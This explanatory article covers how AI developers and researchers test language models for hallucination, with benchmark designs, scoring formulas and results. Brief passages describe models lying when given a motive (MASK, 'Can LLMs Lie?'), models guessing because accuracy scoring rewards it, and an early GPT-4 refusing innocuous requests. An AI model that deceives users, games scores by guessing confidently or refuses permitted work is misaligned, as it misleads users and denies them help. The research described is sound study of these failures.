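# Testing AI systems for hallucination, and using the results to restrict behaviour and warn users

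## What a hallucination is and what developers can do about one

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Developers test their models for hallucinations and act on the results by training the model to answer "I don't know" more often, blocking some answers, and warning users that answers may be wrong.

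In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool developed by Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) in *Building pangenome graphs*. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the term. ChatGPT said the meaning depends on context, but then gave its invented answer as one of the most common meanings.

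### Which errors count

The PGGB answers are wrong about the world. A model can also make errors about a document it has been given, for instance by summarising an article and adding a detail that the article does not contain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) calls errors about the world "open-domain" and errors against a supplied text "closed-domain". (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release.) A tester can find a closed-domain error by comparing the answer with the document, but needs an outside source to find an open-domain error, and may not have one.

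Researchers disagree about what that source should be. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge a model's answers against its training data and the text in the prompt. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and after the Paris Games a user asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers 2021, the year of the Tokyo Games, it is wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not count the answer as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They do count a true answer that contradicts a document in the prompt when the user asks what the document says. For example, if the document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where it says they took place, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how such definitions have changed and warns that the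 choice of definition affects what a test measures.

An outdated date does the same damage as an invented one to a user who acts on it, so the broader definition suits most questions about harm. The narrower definition is more useful when a developer is choosing a remedy. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure can prevent invented answers, but it adds no knowledge, so correcting an outdated answer requires newer information, for example from a web search.

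Repeating human misconceptions is another separate problem. Training text contains many popular errors and conspiracy theories, and a model that reproduces one has learned that text accurately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, classify these errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training removes some of them. Cleaner training text would also help, though not with PGGB. Bang and colleagues complain that developers often treat TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as a hallucination test.

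A lie differs from both. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. Whether models have beliefs or intentions in any deep sense is a hard question, but testers can still use the distinction by asking a model the same question with and without a motive to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) does roughly this, comparing a model's plain answers with those it gives when told, for example, to play a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. If the model answers correctly only without the motive, ignorance probably doesn't explain its wrong answer.

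### Why training produces false facts

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it on a huge body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. This produces a base model, which is in effect a very good autocomplete. In the second, post-training, they adjust the base model to give more useful answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people write good replies and rank alternative ones. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used the predictions as a reward signal to adjust GPT-4. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

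Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. Even if every sentence in the training text were true, the model would still produce some falsehoods, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. Spelling does follow patterns that recur constantly, so spelling errors fade as models grow. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning patternless facts to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no image-recognition system could do, however advanced.

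A base model learns from its training text that a date tends to follow the words "was born on". It also learns Einstein's birthday, because that date appears many times. For someone whose birthday never appeared, the model has learned only that a date is likely to come next. So it produces a date, which is right about one time in 365.

Some models never err, of course. One that answers "I don't know" to everything is perfectly safe, and so is one that only recites error-free training text. Both are poor fits to the text as a whole, though, and fit is what pretraining optimises. Kalai and colleagues made the argument exact by turning generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take any base model and use it as a judge, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. Then try this judge on a mixture of half true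 statements and half random errors. The two error rates stand in this relation:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source of the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down. The factor of two is there because true statements make up only half of the mixture. If nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the judge must fail, and so generation must fail too.

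### The share of facts seen once

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a base model's training text, but developers can use a method Alan Turing found to estimate how often the model will get a question whose answer is missing. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. For example, if a birdwatcher has seen most of the species on a list only once, the list is probably still missing many species.

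Kalai and colleagues apply the estimator to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. Let N be the number of training examples, S the number of questions that those examples answer exactly once, and W the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). With probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S/N − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

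The rate on the left is the number of false responses divided by the total number of the model's responses, including abstentions. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know."

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower that floor. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term subtracts half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third subtracts about one and a half points, which leaves a floor near 18% for a calibrated model. With only one million examples, it subtracts almost twelve, and the floor drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs at a rate of no more than roughly S/N, so for large N the estimate is close to the best that calibration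 permits.

The share of birthdays that appear only once in the text indicates roughly how many birthdays it omitted. The unavoidable errors fall on those omitted birthdays, and the model may well correctly reproduce the ones that appear once.

The bound is only a minimum, and sometimes an uninformative one. Country capitals appear so often that the once-seen share is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But book and article references are also widely repeated, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because neural networks store such details poorly compared with a database.

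Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned small language models on synthetic biographies. For one of them, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. For two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. These results are decent evidence for the mechanism, but only weak evidence that any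 particular way of repeating examples would reduce hallucination in a large commercial model.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that developers cannot avoid hallucination just by collecting more text. Using an earlier version of the same framework and weaker assumptions, they show that once a model puts probability on statements outside its training data, it will hallucinate with high probability, however large the data. The proof treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for chemistry. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop that assumption and study discovery, which also requires a model to go beyond its training text. They trained models to propose materials and DNA modifications, and found that training sets with more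 facts that appeared only once led to a larger number of correct proposals that the models could not have seen before.

All of these bounds link error to calibration, and post-training can break that link. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The 20% figure therefore applies to a base model answering a birthday question, and can't be used to estimate how often a finished chatbot errs. They argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because most tests score a lucky guess above an honest "I don't know".

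### From a test result to a response

If a developer's test turns up the PGGB answer, the developer can retrain the model to abstain on similar questions. It can instead leave the model unchanged and restrict the product, for example by adding a separate check that withholds doubtful answers or by blocking a whole topic. Or it can let the answer through with a warning to verify it. Retraining and restriction both risk over-abstention, where the system declines questions that the model would have answered correctly. A warning removes no correct answers, but the user has to check the answer, even though they asked because they did not know it.

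After developers release the product, people ask things that no tester thought of. Developers then use these users' complaints in the next round of tests and training.

The GPT-4 card is an early case of a developer reporting most of this loop in one place. To test for open-domain errors, OpenAI collected real answers that people had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and established the correct facts where it could. For closed-domain errors, it used human reviewers and GPT-4 itself as graders. On these internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The card's hallucination section doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 was wrong. OpenAI also reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA rose to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier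 version. If Bang and colleagues are right about that test, the gain has more to do with general factual accuracy than with inventions of the PGGB kind.

For the retraining, OpenAI trained its reward models on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and on comparisons labelled by people. For closed-domain errors, it used GPT-4 to produce the training data automatically. GPT-4 wrote a response, listed the hallucinations in it, rewrote the response without them, and checked the new version, for up to five rounds. Each pair of original and corrected responses became training data. The weakness of this method is that any error GPT-4 could not spot would remain in the corrected response.

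Restriction played a smaller part. The refusals and usage policies in the GPT-4 system card mainly target harmful requests, such as help with planning an attack, rather than doubtful answers. Even so, OpenAI found a form of over-abstention in an early version of GPT-4, which refused innocuous requests and hedged too much.

OpenAI advised companies building on GPT-4 to document its limitations for users and tell them to evaluate its output critically. It also gave reasons to doubt that such warnings would be enough. Hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who find it reliable on subjects they know will trust it on subjects they don't. Hedged answers might make this worse. Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that users come to trust a model that sounds careful, and OpenAI thought they might also stop noticing the hedges over time.

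## Question tests that separate wrong answers from "I don't know"

To measure hallucination, a tester has to separate wrong answers from abstentions. If replies are marked only right or wrong, an invented meaning of PGGB scores the same zero as an honest "I don't know". Testers therefore add a third mark. In a closed-book test, the model answers short factual questions without search or documents, and a grader marks each reply correct, wrong or abstained.

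### How testers write and grade the questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA quickly became a standard test of this kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. A trainer could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The trainer also supplied a web page as evidence and looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

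Because every question had already defeated at least one model, error rates on SimpleQA should be well above those on everyday questions.

A language model, called a model grader, compares each reply with the reference answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk" counts as wrong. A reply that names both players also counts as wrong, even if it expresses doubt. A reply that tells the user to search the internet counts as an abstention. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two, though answers this short are the easiest kind to grade.

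Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program to write the questions for *AA-Omniscience*. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and they wanted questions closer to professional work than to trivia. The program, which runs on GPT-5, turned facts from authoritative sources into 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It also rewrote or deleted vague questions. For example, one draft asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. That question could have several right answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case of 2020.

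The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grader has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for answers that are nearly complete but lack the right level of detail. For example, the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with those it had already made public. It also revised ambiguous or erroneous questions and added new ones. Models scored two points lower on average than on the original version. The new set has 3,000 questions, and each model is tested on it once. A single run is probably enough, since Jackson and colleagues got almost identical scores when they repeated the original test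 ten times on a sample of models.

### One set of answers, several rates

Let C be the number of correct answers, P partially correct ones, W wrong ones and A abstentions. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so P is zero there. The main measures are:

accuracy = C / (C + P + W + A)

net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + A)

hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) = W / (P + W + A)

hallucination rate (OpenAI, on SimpleQA) = W / (C + W + A)

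Both hallucination rates count wrong answers, but OpenAI divides by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides only by those the model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 an accuracy of 46% on SimpleQA and a hallucination rate of 49%, so the model abstained on about 5% of questions. Under Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience formula, the same answers would give a hallucination rate of 49/54, or 91%.

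Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, shows the same effect. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partially correct answers. So the most knowledgeable model on the list gave wrong answers to about 57% (12/21) of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate, but those questions made up only about 21% of the test.

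Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this is the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. If Carbon answers at least 45 questions in 100 correctly, at most 55 remain, and 4.2% of 55 is about 2.3. Carbon therefore gives at most about 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 12 for Fable.

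Which model is better depends on what the user does with the answers:

- A user who can check answers quickly, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway, loses little from a wrong one and benefits most from high accuracy.
- A user who acts on answers without checking them should look at the share of given answers that are wrong. For Fable that is about 12 out of 91, or 13%.
- A user with obscure questions, like the one about PGGB, will often be asking about things the model doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience rate is the most relevant here, because it covers only the questions that the model failed to get right.

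The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is also useful to developers who want to connect a model to a search engine. If the model reliably abstains when it lacks the answer, each abstention can trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The best model also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading on law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health.

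A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question, and one that abstains on all of them gets a perfect 0%. The third-lowest rate on the v1.1 leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. That rate means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 92% of the questions it did not get right. It probably failed to get a great many questions right, since Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size.

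A model with a lower hallucination rate can still be less reliable when it answers. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku gave wrong answers to 20% of questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, but it abstained on 75%. When it did answer, Claude 3 Haiku was right only 21% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to five of the nine questions in every hundred that it neither got right nor got wrong. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but the denominator would shrink from 21 to 16, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, even though the model would be better in every way a user could notice. Reports therefore need to show the rate next to accuracy.

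Net score avoids this problem, because learning a new answer always raises it. But a model that refuses every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. They note that none of the models came close to refusing everything, and the one that refused most often still answered 42% of questions. This loophole also matters less now that the leading score has risen from 4.8 to 67.

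How often a model abstains has little to do with how capable it is. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists hallucination rates from the original AA-Omniscience as of June 2026. The rates varied widely among four strong models: 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test counts only accuracy, so a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none. Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof that p must be above zero for the best answer, because the list of plausible answers is finite and one of them must be right. Guessing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it beats abstaining whatever information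 the model has about the question.

A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong. It scores higher on accuracy than a model that says "I don't know" 1,000 times.

Kalai and colleagues found the same effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, so it scored higher on accuracy despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

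Those figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate the answers GPT-5-mini withheld were. When it stopped abstaining, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most users would prefer not to see answers that unreliable.

Wei and colleagues tried to discourage guessing with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With N questions in total, it works out as:

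F = 2C / (C + W + N)

Kalai showed that the F-score can still reward guessing. If a guess has probability p of being right, it adds 2p on average to the numerator of F and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F on average whenever 2p is greater than F. Because F can't exceed 1, a guess with a better than even chance of being right always helps on average. Weaker models can gain from much less likely guesses. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it stood to gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

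Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. WildBench grades replies to real user requests out of ten. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't fix this, because developers choose which models to release by their scores on the main tests.

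Some overall scores have started to include hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one index, and now bases 5% of it on the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate and 10% on accuracy in the same test.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

The classic fix is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. The average score from answering is then:

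p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which happens when p(1 + L) is greater than L, or:

p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold, t. The table shows t for several penalties, along with the average score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Correctness threshold t | Average score at p = 80% | Better choice |
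|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | abstain |

A test can reward abstentions instead of penalising errors. Giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentives. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right, as it should when a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0.

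Net score is the case L = 1, multiplied by 100. One wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which is plausible for a quiz but far too lenient for questions about a lift's load limit. Using the figures above, Fable's average score on the same scale would be 67 with a penalty of 1, 43 with a penalty of 3, and −29 with a penalty of 9. Carbon, if its accuracy is exactly 45%, would score about 43, 38 and 24. Carbon overtakes Fable at a penalty of about 3.5, or lower if Carbon's accuracy is higher than 45%. So someone who considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a right one is good should prefer Carbon.

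That comparison slightly disadvantages Fable, because its instructions didn't include the heavy penalty for errors. It might have abstained more if they had.

The threshold is useful only if the model can roughly estimate its chance of being right. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models how confident they were in each answer. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but every model overstated its accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and found that the answers a model repeated most often were the most likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct.

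### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, where testers include the scoring rule in the question. For example, the question could end with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit. The same model can then guess freely in one test and abstain in another, as people do. The tester also doesn't have to decide how serious each error would be.

Existing tests already do parts of this. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's corrected version of SimpleQA, which the research group Epoch AI runs with the opposite instruction. The prompt on Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and Epoch AI reports plain accuracy. This is an open rubric with L = 0. Artificial Analysis has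 also adapted the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by adding an option to decline.

To see whether open rubrics would change which methods developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the model abstains. The idea is that invented answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next.

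Each cell in the table shows the result without this check, then with it, in percentage points. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Wrong answers, ordinary prompt | Score, open rubric, L = 0 | Score, open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
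| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the ordinary prompt, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer trying to rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

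The result at L = 0 is less impressive than it looks. Abstaining earns no points there, so Kalai and colleagues changed the check to have the model pick the better answer when the two disagreed, instead of abstaining. The gain shows that a second attempt is useful, but abstaining would still have lowered the score.

The check also raises net scores without an open rubric. With the ordinary prompt, which didn't mention any penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28, and the other three models' scores rose too. A tester could therefore get developers to adopt the check just by penalising errors, without telling the model.

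The results without the check are a stronger argument for open rubrics. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, with smaller gains for the other two models. The models could evidently distinguish some of their bad guesses from their good ones, and they withheld some of the bad ones when the prompt stated the penalty. When the prompt said there was no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had also been withholding some right answers.

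But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. This is a clear sign of overconfidence that an accuracy test can't detect.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow rubrics perfectly in tests and still guess when an ordinary user asks about PGGB, so it makes sense to test prompts both with and without a rubric. The three marks are also crude, since "I would guess 1972" is neither a confident assertion nor an abstention.

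### Questions about things that don't exist

Testers can avoid the need for a reference answer by asking about something they have made up. Any substantive answer is then wrong.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, used this method to find out whether language models could help fill in databases of microbe traits. They invented 200 species names, 50 of each of four kinds: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), pseudo-Latin names ("Solispira lumina"), real genera with invented species names ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), and invented genera with real species names ("Temporibacter coli"). They asked 57 models to rate the amount of information available about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and to reply "NA" if the species was not real or the model had no information about it.

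Across all models, 34% of replies rated a species that does not exist. The hallucination rate, here the share of all invented names that received a rating, ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct. It was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference for one weak model, llama-3-8b-instruct. With a short prompt, it rated 98% of the invented names. A longer prompt that told it to answer "NA" for unrecognised species reduced this only to 97.5%. An even longer prompt that defined each rating level, for instance by number of scientific articles, reduced it to 74%.

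These tests are inexpensive, and nobody can dispute the answer key. But a model can pass them by refusing every question, so they need a matching set of real items. Münch and colleagues also tested real species, though on fewer models, and found that gpt-5-nano replied "NA" about twice as often as other models, so general caution probably explains part of its excellent result.

Recognising an invented name is also a different skill from knowing when not to guess about a real one. The model gpt-5-nano rejected 199 of 200 made-up microbes, but on SimpleQA Verified it answered 42% of the questions and got only 24% of those right. It therefore gave about 32 wrong answers per hundred questions asked.

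### Wrong labels, leaked questions and narrow topics

Some correct answers are marked wrong because the reference answer is mistaken. To estimate how many, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. The model grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues checked each one and found that 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, so the researchers estimated the test's error rate at around 3%. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years.

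A 3% error rate in the test's labels hardly matters for GPT-4o, which got 61% of the questions wrong. But if a better model got only 12% wrong, faulty labels could account for up to a quarter of its apparent errors.

Haas and colleagues found more problems in SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because one trainer had found an easy way to write them. Almost a third of all the answers were dates. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped or corrected questions with conflicting sources. They also allowed a margin of error for numbers. The original grader had marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282.

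The corrections to sources and numbers raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed the easiest remaining questions, which left 1,000 questions and lowered the model's score to 55.6. On average, models score about the same on the old and new versions, but Claude Opus 4, for example, lost 4 points, and o4-mini gained almost 3.

They also removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the websites with the answers restrict how AI developers use their pages. This was a courtesy to publishers, but it may have removed questions about some of the facts that models had the least chance to learn.

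The new test also changes the grading rules. Suppose a model lists three possible answers, one of them right, with a note that it can't choose between them. The original SimpleQA grader counts this as wrong, and the new one counts it as an abstention. If a model often responds this way, the same model would have a lower hallucination rate on the new test.

Contamination can also make scores misleading. If the test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model can recite the answers, and its score no longer measures how it handles facts it has rarely seen. All of SimpleQA is public. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, and for version 1.1 it removed those and released a new public sample. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated at launch (r = 0.991), with an average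 difference of 0.2 points. This provides a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training. The close match at launch doesn't rule out contamination, since Artificial Analysis chose the public questions to match the private ones and had only just released them.

Search can also spoil a closed-book test. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models can use tools, so a SimpleQA result means little unless the tester says search was off.

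The range of questions is still narrow. About 3,500 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions had Wikipedia as a source. AA-Omniscience covers more professional subjects, but all of its questions are in English, and many of its sources come from the US and the UK. Jackson and colleagues warn that using GPT-5 to write its questions could favour GPT-5 models, and suggest using several models in future versions. Every question on both tests has one short answer, whereas a chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs with dozens of factual claims. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

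## Checking long answers and citations claim by claim

A chatbot's biography of a scientist may contain forty facts, two of them wrong. A single right-or-wrong mark for the whole reply would not show how much of it is correct, so testers split long answers into separate claims. They drop any that nobody could check, look for evidence on the rest, label each claim, and turn the labels into a score.

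### Splitting and scoring an answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this method its standard form. They split biographies written by models into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each against a fixed source such as Wikipedia. The score for one answer is its precision:

precision = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

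A model's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answers.

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about SimpleQA:

OpenAI published the SimpleQA test in 2024. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, which cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. A language model grades each reply as correct, wrong or partially correct.

A tester could check it against the paper that introduced SimpleQA:

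| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA is an excellent test | dropped | opinion |
| OpenAI published SimpleQA | supported | |
| SimpleQA came out in 2024 | supported | |
| Human trainers wrote the questions | supported | |
| SimpleQA has 4,326 questions | supported | |
| The questions cover diverse topics | supported | |
| The questions cover time-sensitive knowledge | unsupported | answers must not change over time |
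| A language model grades the replies | supported | |
| The grades are correct, wrong and partially correct | unsupported | the third grade is for abstentions |

The source supports six of the eight checkable claims, so precision is 75%. The claim about time-sensitive knowledge comes from an example in *HalluHard* by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026). It is a typical hallucination, in that the paper exists and most of the description is right.

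The score depends on how finely the tester splits the text. If the tester split the last claim into three, one for each grade, the source would support eight of the ten claims, and precision would rise to 80% though the answer would be the same.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: there is no room for dispute about whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a simple biography but less so for medical advice, where a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong publication year.

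Precision also rewards short answers. If the chatbot had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100% with only two checkable claims. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts or abstaining more often.

LongFact, a later set of questions that ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, comes with a score that also counts how much the model wrote. The tester chooses a number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain, based on the length people prefer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

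F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 8, the full answer about SimpleQA has 75% precision and 75% recall, so it scores 75%. The first sentence alone has 100% precision but only 25% recall, so it scores 40%.

Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 92.8% on LongFact but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. The choice of K also makes a large difference, as GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% with K = 64 and 66.4% with K = 178. Because any supported claim counts towards K, a model can score well while leaving out the one fact the user needed.

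A low error rate per claim can result in a high error rate per answer. If 1% of claims are wrong, errors are independent, and each answer contains 50 claims, about 39% of answers will contain at least one error. In practice, errors probably cluster in answers on obscure subjects, which would lower this share.

### Finding the evidence

A fixed source such as Wikipedia can't be used to check facts it doesn't cover. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), a grader released with LongFact, searches Google instead. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For each claim, it writes a search query, then uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it judges whether the results support the claim.

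SAFE reads only the search snippets, not the full pages. Fan and colleagues point out that it can therefore reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

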